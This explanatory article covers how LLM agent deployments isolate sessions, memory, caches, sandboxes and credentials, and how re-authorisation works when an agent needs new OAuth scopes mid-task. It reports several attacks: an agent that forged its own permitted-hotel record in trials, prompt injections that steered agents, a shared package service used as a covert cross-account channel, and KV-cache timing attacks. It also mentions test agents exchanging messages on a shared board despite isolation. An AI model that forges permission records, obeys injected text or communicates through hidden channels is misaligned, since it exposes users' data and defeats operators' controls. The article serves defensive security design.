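# Isolation of sessions, caches and memory in LLM agent deployments, and re-authorisation when an agent's authority grows mid-task

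## What an agent keeps between requests, and what isolation means

An LLM agent is a large language model joined to ordinary software, called the harness, that lets it act. The model proposes a step, such as opening a file or querying a database, and the harness runs the tool needed and returns the result. This repeats until the work is done. The harness also builds the model's input and enforces permissions. Companies often run one agent for many people at once, on shared machines and with shared data stores, so material belonging to one person or task can reach another. An agent can also need permissions partway through a task that nobody gave it at the start.

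A company's expense agent might serve two employees, Ana and Ben. Ana asks it to summarise her invoices. An hour later, Ben asks it how much he has spent on travel this year. None of Ana's data should appear in Ben's answer, and whether any does depends mostly on the software around the model.

A model call keeps nothing by itself. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), the model samples each response from a distribution conditioned on the whole conversation so far, with every earlier prompt and response joined end to end. If the agent seems to recall what Ana wrote two messages ago, the harness has sent those messages again. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that longer input helps recall within a session, but nothing in it carries over to later sessions unless software stores it and fetches it back.

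### Where state lives

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) describes the loop run by OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and its relatives. When a message arrives, a gateway checks whether the sender may talk to the agent. The harness fetches the session's stored history, then any saved memories that look relevant, and sends both to the model with the agent's standing instructions and tool descriptions. If the model's answer contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result and calls the model again with the longer text. The session and memory lookups determine whose records the model uses. If either lookup returns the wrong person's records, the model will answer Ben using Ana's invoices, even though the model itself is working as intended.

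Those two stores are only part of the picture. A deployed agent can have at least seven places where something of a request stays behind:

| Place | What it holds | Who writes to it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The text for one model call: instructions, conversation, retrieved records, tool results | The harness, from users' messages, stores and tools | The model; the harness too, if it saves the conversation for the next call |
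| KV (key-value) cache | Intermediate results for text the model has already processed | The serving system, as a by-product of each call | The serving system, when a later prompt begins with the same text |
| Semantic cache | Past questions with their answers | The harness, or a gateway in front of the model | Anyone whose new question is similar enough to an old one |
| Long-term memory | Facts, preferences and procedures for later sessions | The agent, by saving or summarising; sometimes users or other agents | The harness, which puts matching records into later contexts |
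| Sandbox files | Downloads, scripts, half-finished results | Tools, and code that the agent runs | Any later code in the same environment |
| Stored credentials | Access tokens, keys, passwords | Users and administrators who connect accounts; the harness | Tools that call outside services; the agent's own code, if the keys lie within its reach |
| Logs | Prompts, tool calls, results, errors | The harness, the tools, the serving system | Operators and auditors; in some designs the agent |

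The column of writers is incomplete, because most of these places also have indirect writers. Anyone who can send Ana an invoice can put text into her context, and that text may then reach long-term memory. Lin and colleagues count any web page or document that the agent reads as a route into long-term memory, since the agent may summarise it and save the summary. Logs are also easy to overlook. They hold tool results that the user never saw, and Pirch and colleagues list session logs among the resources that the model in an OpenClaw-style agent can reach directly.

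The rows also overlap. Pirch and colleagues distinguish persistent state (identity files, credentials, permissions) from ephemeral state (the task queue, session history, tool outputs, logs), but note that a memory update can make ephemeral state persistent. Lin and colleagues describe a recommender system, KVUse, that stores the KV cache of a user's profile for reuse across requests. A cache meant to save computing time then serves as long-term memory, and protecting only the memory database leaves it exposed.

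Agent deployments often separate one user's memories from another's with a condition in a database query. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) surveys three products and finds that ChatGPT and Claude bind each memory to the user's account. Mem0, a memory layer that developers add to their own agents, keeps all records in the same physical storage and separates them by filtering on user, agent, run and application identifiers. This can work well as long as the harness supplies the right identifier every time. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) argues that the same boundaries must also hold when software merges, publishes, deletes or audits memories, not just when it reads them.

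### User, tenant, session and task

Systems commonly assign state to one of four kinds of owner. A user is the authenticated person the agent acts for. A tenant is an organisation whose users and data the service keeps separate from those of other organisations. A task is one piece of work that a user has asked for, from request to completion. A session is a series of requests that the system groups together.

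Tasks and sessions do not always begin and end together. Ana may ask for the invoice summary and then for the hotel limit in Lisbon in the same chat window, which makes two tasks in one session. If she closes the laptop with the summary half done and continues on her phone the next morning, one task may span two sessions. A technical unit of execution can't stand in for a task either. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, define a round of execution as beginning with a user's query and ending when the agent issues no further tool calls or messages, but a single task can take many such rounds if the agent has to come back with questions.

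The session is the most arbitrary of the four. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools, used to let a server assign a session identifier and store data for each client. Vaswani (2026) explains in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* that the protocol left this choice to whoever built the server. The July 2026 revision dropped sessions. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server that needs to connect one call with the next now issues a handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary tool argument. State can still persist between calls, tied to the handle, so the server still has to check that the handle belongs to the user who presents it.

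One user may also act for several tenants, as when an outside accountant works for several companies with one login. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) studied a service where each tenant is a hotel and some operators manage several. If the agent names the hotel in its tool call and the service checks only that the operator may see that hotel, an agent misled by hostile text can read the data of every hotel the operator manages, and each check will pass. In 41 trials, the agent was given a plausible pretext for looking beyond its task. It did so in 26 of them, and the service served all 26 requests even though its checks worked correctly. The researchers then removed the hotel parameter from the tools, so that no tool call could express such a request. In 12 of 56 trials, however, the agent got round this by forging the record of its permitted hotels, which was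 stored where it could write.

Baig and colleagues' remedy is to take the permitted set from a signed credential and never from the model's output. This protects one user's tenants from another user. As their security goal acknowledges, it does not by itself confine the agent to the hotel that the operator had in mind. They also assume exactly one user per session, which is not true of a team channel where Ana and Ben both write to the agent. A boundary around each user is therefore not enough, and some boundaries have to be set around the task.

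### Isolation as non-interference

Isolation means that one user's or task's actions cannot change, or be inferred from, what another receives, except through channels that policy allows. It is based on non-interference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. In *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, Rushby (1992) writes that a domain u does not interfere with a domain v if "no action performed by u can influence subsequent outputs seen by v". The formal definition compares two runs of the system, one with everything that Ana and Ben do and one with Ana's actions deleted, and requires that Ben see the same outputs in both.

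An access rule is a weaker requirement. For long-term memory, Lin and colleagues give the natural rule that, whatever the query, retrieval returns only records the person asking is authorised to read. A system can obey this rule and still let Ana influence Ben, for example through a summary that blends several people's records, and Lin and colleagues ask for a separate check on such derived text. Rushby similarly complained that perverse implementations could satisfy the letter of access-control definitions and still be obviously insecure.

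"The same thing both times" is too strict for a language model, though. Ben can send one prompt twice and get two different answers with Ana on holiday. The fix is to compare probabilities, as Gaboardi and Stoughton, in *Probabilistic Noninterference*, do for programs that make random choices: the outputs that an observer can see must have the same distribution whatever the hidden inputs were. For the expense agent this becomes

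P(Y = y | a, b) = P(Y = y | a′, b)

where Y is what Ben receives, b is everything Ben has done, and a and a′ are any two things that Ana might have done, including nothing at all. The equality has to hold for every possible y, b, a and a′. Ben's answers may vary from one try to the next, but Ana's behaviour must not shift the odds.

If Y includes response time, a shared KV cache can break the equality even when every word of Ben's answer is correct. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) reports experiments in which sharing this cache among requests with identical openings let researchers recover large portions of other users' queries. *Topic 18*, a set of Purdue University lecture notes, says the original definition also assumes that the system contains nothing sensitive when it starts. A recycled sandbox with Ana's downloads still on the disk fails that condition. The notes add that watching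 a single run cannot enforce non-interference, because the property depends on comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

The equation requires both confidentiality, which means that Ben learns nothing about Ana, and integrity, which means that Ana does not alter Ben's result. Mathematically these are the same statement, seen from Ana's side and from Ben's, but in practice one can fail without the other. Ben may infer from a suspiciously quick reply that someone has already asked his question, even though his answer is unaffected. The second kind of failure, contamination, needs no attacker. For example, a note saved during Ana's task that all amounts are in dollars may make Ben's totals wrong without revealing anything about her.

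An attacker makes the problem worse. Ji and colleagues tested a smart-home agent whose context mixed a guest's instruction with the owner's request. They found that the guest could still feasibly get the front door opened even under SecAlign, a defence that fine-tunes the model to resist injected instructions. Garby and colleagues formally separate secrecy from trust by labelling each value as secret, untrusted, both or neither. A program in their language can accept an untrusted value through an explicit command that an auditor can find, and they prove that the guarantee for secrets still holds when it does.

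Taken literally, the equation would also forbid influence that everyone wants. If Ana runs the finance team and publishes a new hotel limit, Ben's answer about hotels ought to change. The Purdue notes give the older example of a login screen, whose response must depend on the secret password, so no useful login can be free of interference. Rushby handles such cases by naming the permitted channels. In his example of an encryption device, messages may pass from the plaintext side to the network side only through the encryption unit or a bypass for address headers. For the expense agent, Ana may influence Ben only through the published travel policy. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) builds the exception into a definition for agents, which compares only inputs that agree on everything the policy lets through. With that condition added for a and a′, the equation describes the isolation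 a company would want.

Alpay and Alpay also distinguish between telling the model to ignore other tenants' records and filtering those records out before the call, a distinction that applies to every place in the table. An instruction in the prompt leaves the records in the model's input, so any protection depends on how the model behaves. Filtering them out closes the channel. The experiments used two very small models, but this point follows from the definitions and would hold for a large one.

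### OAuth and the duplicate payment

A task starts with authority as well as data. Authority is the set of actions on resources that the agent may perform at a given moment, and many deployments represent it as OAuth tokens. OAuth is a standard that lets an application act on someone's account at another service without holding the person's password. An authorisation server checks who the user is, obtains consent or applies the company's policy, and issues an access token. The token carries scopes, named permissions such as files:read. The application attaches the token to each request, and the resource server, which holds the files or the payments, checks the token and refuses whatever its scopes do not cover. A scope names a kind of action but does not by itself record which task the permission was for.

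Ana's summary needs files:read, so her task starts with a token for that scope alone. While working, the agent finds that the company has paid one invoice twice. Correcting this needs payments:write, which the token lacks. Ji and colleagues count any action outside the minimum that the user's request requires as privilege escalation, so even a helpful correction qualifies, because Ana asked only for a summary. However, their definition assumes an oracle that supplies this minimum, and real deployments have none. Ana may be glad to have the payment fixed, or she may have no right to fix it. Any growth of authority beyond the grant for the task is an escalation, whether or not anyone means harm, and permitting it requires re-authorisation, which is a new decision by someone or something entitled to make it.

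Re-authorisation is only as reliable as the isolation it depends on. Suppose a badly filtered memory search puts one of Ben's records into Ana's context, so that two legitimate payments to two people look like one payment made twice. Ana receives a clear request to take back the apparent duplicate, which she has the right to approve. She approves it, and the company takes back money it owed to Ben. A better approval screen would not have helped much, because the evidence on it was wrong.

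Isolation without re-authorisation is not enough either. A harness might, for convenience, start every task with both scopes. Nothing of Ana's reaches Ben, and the equation holds. But if the agent misreads an invoice, or a supplier has planted a line in one, the agent can now transfer money when the user asked only for a summary.

Isolation and re-authorisation both affect the credential store. If Ana approves the correction and the harness saves the new token where later tasks look for theirs, Ben's tasks can use the authority she granted. So can her own next task, which may have nothing to do with payments. Isolation therefore has to fix whose data and authority a task starts with, and re-authorisation has to govern how that authority may change during the task. When Ben sends his next request, an hour after Ana has approved a payment, the agent that answers him should still only be able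 to read files.

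## Sessions and the environments in which agents run code

When Ben sends his next request, the service has to find his earlier messages before the agent can answer. Most services do this with a session identifier, a string that the application creates when a conversation begins and that accompanies every later request. The server uses it to load whatever is stored for that session, such as the conversation so far, a half-finished report, or a running container with Ben's files inside. The identifier alone locates this data but doesn't show who sent the request.

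The server has to establish who is calling from something other than the identifier, usually the access token sent with the same request, which it can verify. If the server verifies the token but then loads whatever the identifier points to without checking that it belongs to the caller, one legitimate user can access what belongs to another.

### A valid login and someone else's session

Suppose Ana's session identifier ends up in a log that Ben can read. Ben logs in as himself and sends a request with his own valid token and Ana's identifier. The server accepts the token, finds Ana's session and continues the conversation as though she had written. Ben may now be able to read her invoices without her password, and whatever he writes goes into the context that the agent will later use to answer her.

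The official Python toolkit for building MCP servers had this fault until 2026. According to *CVE-2026-52869* (2026), in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, versions before 1.27.2 matched requests to existing sessions by the identifier alone, so another logged-in client who knew the identifier could insert messages into the session. The entry rates the fault's severity at 7.1 out of 10. The identifiers were random, so an attacker would first have had to obtain one, for example from a log or network traffic (Positive Technologies, *PT-2026-60667*).

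The repaired version records who created each session. If anyone else presents the identifier, the server gives the same "not found" answer as for a session that never existed, so the caller doesn't learn that the identifier is real. The toolkit records the OAuth client, meaning the application that holds the token, but it adds the individual user only if the server's token-checking code supplies one. If a company sends all its employees through one gateway, they share one OAuth client. Positive Technologies warns that such deployments must supply the user as well, since otherwise the server would separate clients from one another but not the users who share a client.

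Model Context Protocol's security guidance recommends making the user part of the storage key. The server then looks up

state = store[verified user : identifier]

where the user comes from the verified token and only the identifier comes from the request. When Ben presents Ana's identifier, the server looks under Ben's name and finds nothing. This is sturdier than a separate ownership check, which a developer can forget in one tool out of thirty. It does depend on the user half of the key being out of the caller's reach. In Baig and colleagues' hotel experiments, the agent got round a restriction by forging a record that it could write to, and a user name that the client or the model fills in would have the same weakness.

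### MCP without sessions

MCP dropped sessions in July 2026. They had relied on a header, Mcp-Session-Id, which a server could send in reply to a client's opening handshake and which the client then had to repeat with every request. In *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, the proposal that removed sessions, Alexander (2026) argued that server developers could not know what a session would correspond to. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call. Most desktop programs opened one at launch and kept it until the user quit, so all the conversations in the window shared it. Web clients typically opened one per page load. A developer who stored Ana's working data "per session" might therefore lose it before the next call, or find three of her tasks using it at once.

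A session also put everything inside one boundary. In Alexander's example, a main agent starts several helper agents to shop for a single order. The helpers should fill the same basket, but each needs its own browser, or they will keep navigating away from pages the others are using. But helpers that share a session share both the basket and the browser, and helpers with separate sessions share neither.

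The 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed the handshake and the header (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Every request now carries its own protocol version and client details, and any copy of the server can answer it. Servers now issue handles instead, such as a basket number, but Alexander stresses that the protocol has no concept of them. A handle is just a string in a tool's result and later in a tool's argument, so the protocol can't enforce any rule about who may use it.

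Few public servers seem to have depended on the old arrangement. Alexander cites a survey in which a language model classified the code of 1,000 open-source MCP servers. The survey found that 90% never referred to the session identifier, 2.5% stored application data under it, and 0.5% tied login material to it. However, a random sample of public code may not represent the servers that hold company data such as invoices.

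"Stateless" describes only the protocol, so the data stored behind the server may still not be isolated. Ana's half-finished expense claim is still in a database there, and if Ben can open it with her handle, the failure is the same one the Python toolkit had. Descope, which sells login software, notes that the old guidance already told developers to key session data by user and session identifier. The new guidance gives the same rule with "handle" in place of "session identifier".

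The change makes the check more urgent in one respect, because session identifiers travelled in a header, outside the conversation, while handles appear in tool results. Alexander expects handles to turn up in chat logs, in the prompts of helper agents, in copied text and perhaps on other people's screens. He advises developers that "possession is not authorization". A server without logins can check only possession, so he recommends handles with at least 128 bits of randomness and a limited lifetime. The randomness makes handles impractical to guess, but it doesn't protect a handle that has leaked.

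A server could previously keep a session's data in one machine's memory because the client kept returning to that machine. Now any machine may receive the next call, so shared data has to be stored where all of them can reach it. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, describes handles as moving continuity into a security-sensitive store. Such a store holds both Ana's and Ben's records, and keeping them separate depends on using the correct key.

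Some state travels through the client instead. If a tool needs an answer from the user while it is running, the server sends the question along with some of its working data, and the client returns that data with the answer. In the Model Context Protocol's example, the server asks whether to delete three files, and the data contains their names. A server that acts on the returned data without checking that it is unaltered could delete something else.

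Alexander mentions that users could share work by passing a handle to a colleague, but a server that keys its storage strictly by user will refuse the colleague. Sharing needs an access list like the one behind an online document, where the link identifies the document and the list determines who may open it. Binding a handle to Ana also fails to keep her own tasks apart, because any of her handles in the model's context will pass the ownership check, much as any of the operator's hotels did in Baig and colleagues' service. Alexander counts it as an advantage that the model decides what its helpers share and what stays separate, but this is less attractive when the model has just read a hostile invoice.

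### Why MCP dropped its task list

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses the word "task" for a long-running tool call that the client can check on later, which is narrower than a user's task. An earlier, experimental version let clients list these calls with a method called tasks/list. MCP removed tasks/list along with sessions, on the grounds that no server could scope the list safely without sessions.

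A server can list tasks safely only if it knows who owns them, and the session had been standing in for the owner. The Model Context Protocol's proposal for the redesigned feature says that servers ought to tie every task to an "authorization context", but that in many cases they cannot. The task's identifier is then the only protection, and a method that lists identifiers removes that protection. A server that knows its users could still show each user their own tasks, but the protocol also has to work on servers that can't tell their users apart.

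The same question has come up about the surviving method, which lets a client request one task by its identifier. The security firm Mindgard claims in *The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension* that the published rules for tasks do not require a server to check who is asking. According to Mindgard, the proposal listed four security requirements and only three reached the final text. The official test suite names the missing requirement but excludes it on the grounds that a test of network messages cannot check it. The Model Context Protocol's general security guidance forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as authentication and gives a workflow identifier as an example of a handle, so a careful developer would still add the right check. But a developer who works only from the rules for tasks could build a compliant server that gives Ana's results to anyone who has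 the task's identifier.

### Processes, containers and microVMs

Careful lookups control which records the harness loads, but they restrict code much less. If an agent writes and runs a script to add up Ana's invoices, that script can search the machine without going through those lookups. The kind of environment it runs in determines what it can find.

| Environment | What it has to itself | What it shares with its neighbours |
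|---|---|---|
| Process | Its memory | The operating system's kernel and, by default, the machine's files and network |
| Container | Its own view of files, processes and network | The kernel |
| MicroVM | Its own kernel, memory and virtual disk | The physical machine and the hypervisor, the software that divides the machine up |

The kernel is the core of an operating system, through which every program reaches files, memory and devices. If one agent program runs scripts for both Ana and Ben as ordinary processes under one account, the kernel gives both scripts the same permissions, so Ben's script can read Ana's downloads. Containers give each script a separate view of the machine, in which the other's files don't appear. But the containers share one kernel, and a flaw in it can expose every container on the machine. A microVM is a virtual machine cut down so that it starts quickly. Each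 microVM has its own kernel, so code that takes over that kernel must still get past the hypervisor to reach anything outside the microVM.

Both of the stronger kinds are in commercial use. According to Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities*, ChatGPT's data-analysis tool runs code in Docker containers that the system launches in response to a conversation. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service companies use to run their own agents, uses microVMs, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) documents the design in some detail.

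According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, the company's application generates a session identifier of at least 33 characters. When AgentCore receives the first request with that identifier, it starts a microVM for that session alone. Later requests with the same identifier reach the same microVM, with the same files and memory. By default, AgentCore shuts the microVM down and clears its memory after 15 minutes without activity, or after eight hours even if it is still active. Another session should therefore not receive a sandbox with Ana's downloads still on the disk.

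However, the session lasts longer than the machine. If Ana returns the next morning with the old identifier, AgentCore starts a new microVM under the same session. If the company has turned on persistent storage, her files are available in the new microVM, including any left from an earlier task.

AWS also warns that "AgentCore does not enforce session-to-user mappings", so the company must keep track of which session belongs to whom. If its software attaches Ana's session identifier to Ben's request, AgentCore will deliver the request to Ana's microVM, even when the hypervisor is working correctly. AWS's sample code builds the identifier from a user number and a conversation number, though a comment in the code suggests a random one. Identifiers built from those numbers are easy to guess, and they are safe only if the company's software checks every request against its record of who owns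 each session.

There is little separation inside the microVM. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* explains that the agent runs as the machine's only user, so on persistent storage the system records file permissions but does not enforce them. If Ana and Ben share a session, as in a team channel, either one's script can read the other's files. Any code in the microVM can also obtain the credentials of the agent's execution role, the set of AWS permissions that the company has given the agent. This role belongs to the agent rather than to each user, so if it can read the whole invoice table, two separate microVMs can both read everybody's invoices. AWS advises giving the role only the permissions that the agent needs.

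A newer version of the service relaxes some of these limits. InfoQ (2026) reports that companies can now run AgentCore agents on ordinary cloud servers, with sessions of up to fourteen days and several agents on one host. The microVM remains the default for short requests. The new option suits long jobs and agents that need to work closely together, but it leaves more state in place for longer, on a host shared with more agents.

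### The package service that every container could write to

The table leaves out what an environment can reach over the network. On 8 September 2026, Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, reported that ChatGPT's containers had a hidden network channel between accounts. According to OffSeq's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (2026), a machine-written summary that keeps the title of Check Point's report, the containers had no direct internet access and could not contact one another. But they could all reach the same internal service, which supplied software packages.

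A package service that containers used for downloads also let them attach text or binary data to items in its store, and it did not separate those notes by account. Check Point tested this with two accounts. A note written from one account's container "was fully readable from a different account's container moments later", according to a passage quoted in TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. The notes could also carry larger data if the researchers split it into pieces.

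On its own, this would only let two cooperating containers exchange messages. To harm someone, an attacker also had to get an instruction into the victim's session, for example through a shared conversation or a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that another user has configured. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* reports that, in the demonstration, the victim's session then carried out a hidden task with its existing permissions and relayed the result to another ChatGPT account. The attacker did not need a stolen password or their own server. What they could get depended on which services the victim had connected, and could include email if the victim had linked Gmail. Gulf News cautions that a demonstration does not mean attackers are reading every account.

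OffSeq's summary of the same day lists the patch status as not yet confirmed and notes that, with a cloud service, the provider would normally make the repair. Check Point Research had reported a different leak in ChatGPT's code environment that March, in *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026). In that leak, data escaped from the container to the public internet. In the September leak, it moved to another account, so closing the earlier route would not necessarily have closed this one.

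The data crossed through requests that the containers were allowed to make, so stronger isolation between containers would not have stopped the leak. A microVM with the same access would have leaked the same way. Monitoring for traffic to unfamiliar internet addresses would also have missed the leak, because the data came out inside another ChatGPT account. In the terms of Rushby's channel control, the package service was a channel between accounts that no policy had specified.

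The description suggests two fixes. The operator can remove the containers' write access to the service, or it can file each note under the verified account that wrote it. The second fix applies the rule for state handles to a package store. The same AWS guide gives a small example of the first, read-only approach. For agents on a private network, it recommends a policy that limits one route to Amazon's file storage to reading from the single bucket that holds the parts of container images. Agents can then fetch their software by that route but can't use it to leave data for other agents.

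Agents can use such a meeting place without an outside attacker. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI test agents had exchanged messages on a shared board.

### Two faults without an attacker

Ordinary programming errors can also expose data across the same boundaries. In June 2025 Asana, which makes project-management software, took its new MCP server offline after finding a bug that could have exposed one organisation's data to MCP users in another.

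Data can reach the wrong person even when the lookup is correct. In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. Its servers kept user data in Redis, a fast in-memory store, and requests shared a set of connections to it. OpenAI traced the problem to the open-source library that managed those connections. If the server cancelled a request after sending a query to Redis but before reading the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it. OpenAI said the fault might also have exposed payment-related details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.

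A key made of user and identifier would not have prevented this, because the server could request Ben's record under Ben's own key and still receive Ana's. OpenAI later added a check that the data returned from the cache belonged to the user who had requested it.

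## Caches shared between users

Every Redis record had an owner, so OpenAI could check each reply against the user who had asked for it. A prompt cache is harder to divide by user because much of its content belongs to no one user. The expense agent's harness starts Ana's and Ben's prompts with the same instructions and tool descriptions, and a serving system that processes them once saves time on every later request. But the cache also stores the results of processing whatever follows the instructions, such as Ana's invoices.

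### How a prefix cache works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a key and a value, two lists of numbers that it uses when processing later tokens. In the kind of model behind nearly all chat services, these numbers depend only on the token and the tokens before it. If two prompts open with the same 2,000 tokens, the serving system can reuse the keys and values it computed for those tokens in the first prompt when it processes the second, even if the rest of the prompts differ.

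vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, does this block by block. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, sets out the steps. The engine cuts the prompt into blocks, by default of 16 tokens. It gives each block an identifier using a hash function H, which turns any input into a short string that is in practice unique to it:

h₀ = H(block 0)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, block j)

Each identifier includes the previous one, so hⱼ stands for block j and everything before it. The engine looks up h₀, then h₁, and continues until it finds no match. It loads the stored results for the blocks that matched, computes the rest and adds them to the cache.

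An early difference between prompts therefore prevents the engine from reusing any cached blocks after it. If the first 1,990 tokens of Ben's prompt match a cached prompt, the engine can reuse 124 blocks, but if only the first five match, it can reuse none.

The cache saves enough time for an outside observer to notice. With a 2,119-token prefix on an Nvidia A100 processor, Addagada measured 149.6 milliseconds to the first token of the reply without the cache and 32.8 with it. A different engine on an Apple M4, with a 781-token prefix, took 1,861 milliseconds without the cache and 173 with it.

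### What a fast reply reveals

The identifiers depend on the text and not on who sent it. If Ben sends a prompt that begins as Ana's did, the engine reuses her entries and his reply starts sooner. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CachePrune*, reduce the leak to a function that an attacker can query:

R(p) = 1 if prompt p reuses cached entries, and 0 otherwise.

Ben infers R(p) from the delay. If he has never sent p and R(p) = 1, somebody else has sent text that begins the same way.

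How much an attacker can learn this way depends on how much of the prompt he already knows. Addagada calculates that guessing one unknown block of 16 tokens, from a vocabulary of 152,000, means searching about 10⁸³ possibilities. But many business prompts are forms, in which an attacker knows every word except one field. If that field is an eight-digit account number, there are only 10⁸ possibilities, and checking whether someone recently asked about a particular account takes a single request. Larger blocks make free text harder to reconstruct, but they don't prevent that check.

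Researchers published three attacks on shared caches in 2024 and 2025. EarlyBird, from September 2024, assumed an engine that matched one token at a time, which let an attacker confirm each guess before making the next. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists EarlyBird's success rate as 89%, at about 113 requests per token, while Addagada gives 100%. vLLM has since removed single-token blocks.

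InputSnatch, from November 2024, assumed that the attacker knew the prompt's template. Addagada reports that it recovered 62% of disease names and 13.5% of symptom descriptions under realistic limits on requests and time. PromptPeek, published at the NDSS security conference in 2025, targeted SGLang, another open-source engine. Chu and colleagues list its success rates as 99% for the user's input, 98% for the template around it and 95% for whole prompts, using 148 to 306 requests per token. Addagada describes PromptPeek as a timing attack, but Wu and colleagues, several of whom also wrote PromptPeek, say that it used scheduling priority. Some engines serve requests that match the cache before those that don't.

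As Addagada points out, these rates don't measure the same thing, because the attackers had different goals and prior knowledge. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) also doubted that EarlyBird's experiments carried over to commercial services. The simulated attack ran without network delay and cleared the cache between measurements. A real attacker can't clear the cache, and each prompt the attacker sends is cached, so repeating a prompt may detect only the attacker's own first attempt. Gu and colleagues failed to extract prompts from commercial services, but did not claim that it was impossible.

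### Separate caches and secret salts

The simplest defence is to give every user a separate cache. Ben then learns from R(p) = 1 only that he has sent p before. This defence doesn't depend on the system correctly identifying which text is sensitive.

The performance lost by keeping users' caches separate depends on how much their prompts overlap. Gu and colleagues expected the loss to be small, reasoning that different users rarely send long matching prefixes. That may hold for people typing free text into a bare model, but every request to the expense agent begins with the same instructions. Chu and colleagues found that reuse across users was low in some workloads and high in others. In one set of multi-turn chats, the cache reuse rate was 31% within a user's own requests and 9% across users. In a set of prompts for many different tasks, the rates were 0% and 63%.

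They also found that separate caches lengthened the wait for the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on a model with 13 billion parameters, and by 8.3% to 38.9% on one with 70 billion. Wu and colleagues report that, for a 10,000-token input, the wait grew as much as fourteenfold when users did not share a cache.

A salt gives the same separation inside one store. It is an extra value that the engine mixes into the hash. KVGov, the design that Addagada published in August 2026, derives each user's salt σ from the user's identity and a secret that only the server holds:

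σ = HMAC(secret, user)

h₀ = H(σ, block 0)

HMAC is a keyed hash, so nobody can compute it without the secret. Every later identifier builds on h₀, so the salt changes the whole chain. When Ben sends Ana's exact words, the engine looks up different identifiers and finds no match. vLLM has offered a salt option, cache_salt, since version 0.9.

Computing the salt added about 1.3 microseconds in Addagada's test. The main drawback, as with separate caches, is that users no longer share cached work. In simulation the salt cut the success rate of all three attacks from 100% to zero, but Addagada says that both figures follow from how the simulation works, so the argument for the salt depends on the hash function.

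The serving engine cannot distinguish Ana from Ben, so the harness or a gateway must derive the salt from the verified user and add it to the request. If clients can set the salt themselves and Ana's is just her user name, Ben can send the same salt and share her cache. A salt for each tenant would separate companies but let colleagues share a cache, from which they might infer things about one another.

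### A hundred users and one system prompt

Suppose a hundred users share a system prompt of 2,000 tokens, which is exactly 125 blocks, and each adds private text after it. The table shows how much work the system prompt requires, assuming its entries stay in the cache after the first request creates them.

| Design | Times processed | System-prompt tokens processed | What the cache reveals about private text |
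|---|---|---|---|
| One cache for everybody | 1 | 2,000 | Whether somebody has sent a given text |
| User's salt from the first block | 100 | 200,000 | Nothing to other users |
| User's salt from the first private block | 1 | 2,000 | Nothing to other users |

The third design corresponds to what Addagada calls boundary salting. The engine leaves the first k blocks (here 125) unsalted and mixes the user's salt into the next one. Each later block inherits the salt through the chain. Every user's prompt starts with the same 125 blocks, so a match there doesn't distinguish Ana from anyone else.

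Estimates support KVGov's design, but nobody has yet measured it in operation. Addagada estimates 41.2 milliseconds to the first token for a 2,000-token shared opening and 119 private tokens, which would keep 93% of the saving from full sharing. With a 1,500-token opening, the share kept would fall to 63%. Addagada extrapolated both figures from timings of the ordinary cache. vLLM's option can apply the salt only from the first block, so the engine would need a second setting to specify where the salt starts.

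If the private text starts in the middle of a block, the engine has to process the shared part of that block again for each user. With 16-token blocks, that is at most 15 tokens per user, or 1,500 for the hundred users.

A mistake about where private text begins would matter more. If the harness writes Ana's name and department at the top of the system prompt, the salt has to start there, and nearly all the sharing disappears. Starting the salt later would expose her details to probing. Addagada proposes using a scan for personal information or a sharing policy to set the boundary. A harness that assembles the prompt itself should be able to record where the user's material starts, which seems safer than relying on a scanner to find it.

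The shared opening may be confidential, because system prompts often contain a company's policies and tool definitions. With boundary salting, another tenant on the same machine can still test guesses about them. Salting the first block by tenant and the first private block by user would protect both the shared opening and each user's private text.

Companies that can't change the serving engine can still change the prompt. Addagada notes that a user-specific token near the beginning gives almost complete isolation but gives up the reuse of cached text between users. By the same logic, a long random string for each user, placed between the system prompt and the first private word, would act much like a boundary salt. It would work best with an engine that matches whole blocks, because one that matches token by token might let an attacker work out the string piece by piece. The model could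 also repeat the string in an answer.

### Sharing only what a classifier clears

Two other designs try to recover more sharing by inspecting the text. SafeKV, from Chu and colleagues, marks every new block as private until a background process has checked it. The process applies fixed rules for things like phone numbers, a small language model for less obvious cases, and a large model where the small one is unsure. Compared with separate caches, SafeKV reduced the added delay by up to 40.58% and raised throughput by up to 2.66 times. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, gives SafeKV's reported success against attacks as above 94% on average, which is lower than the protection a salt gives by construction.

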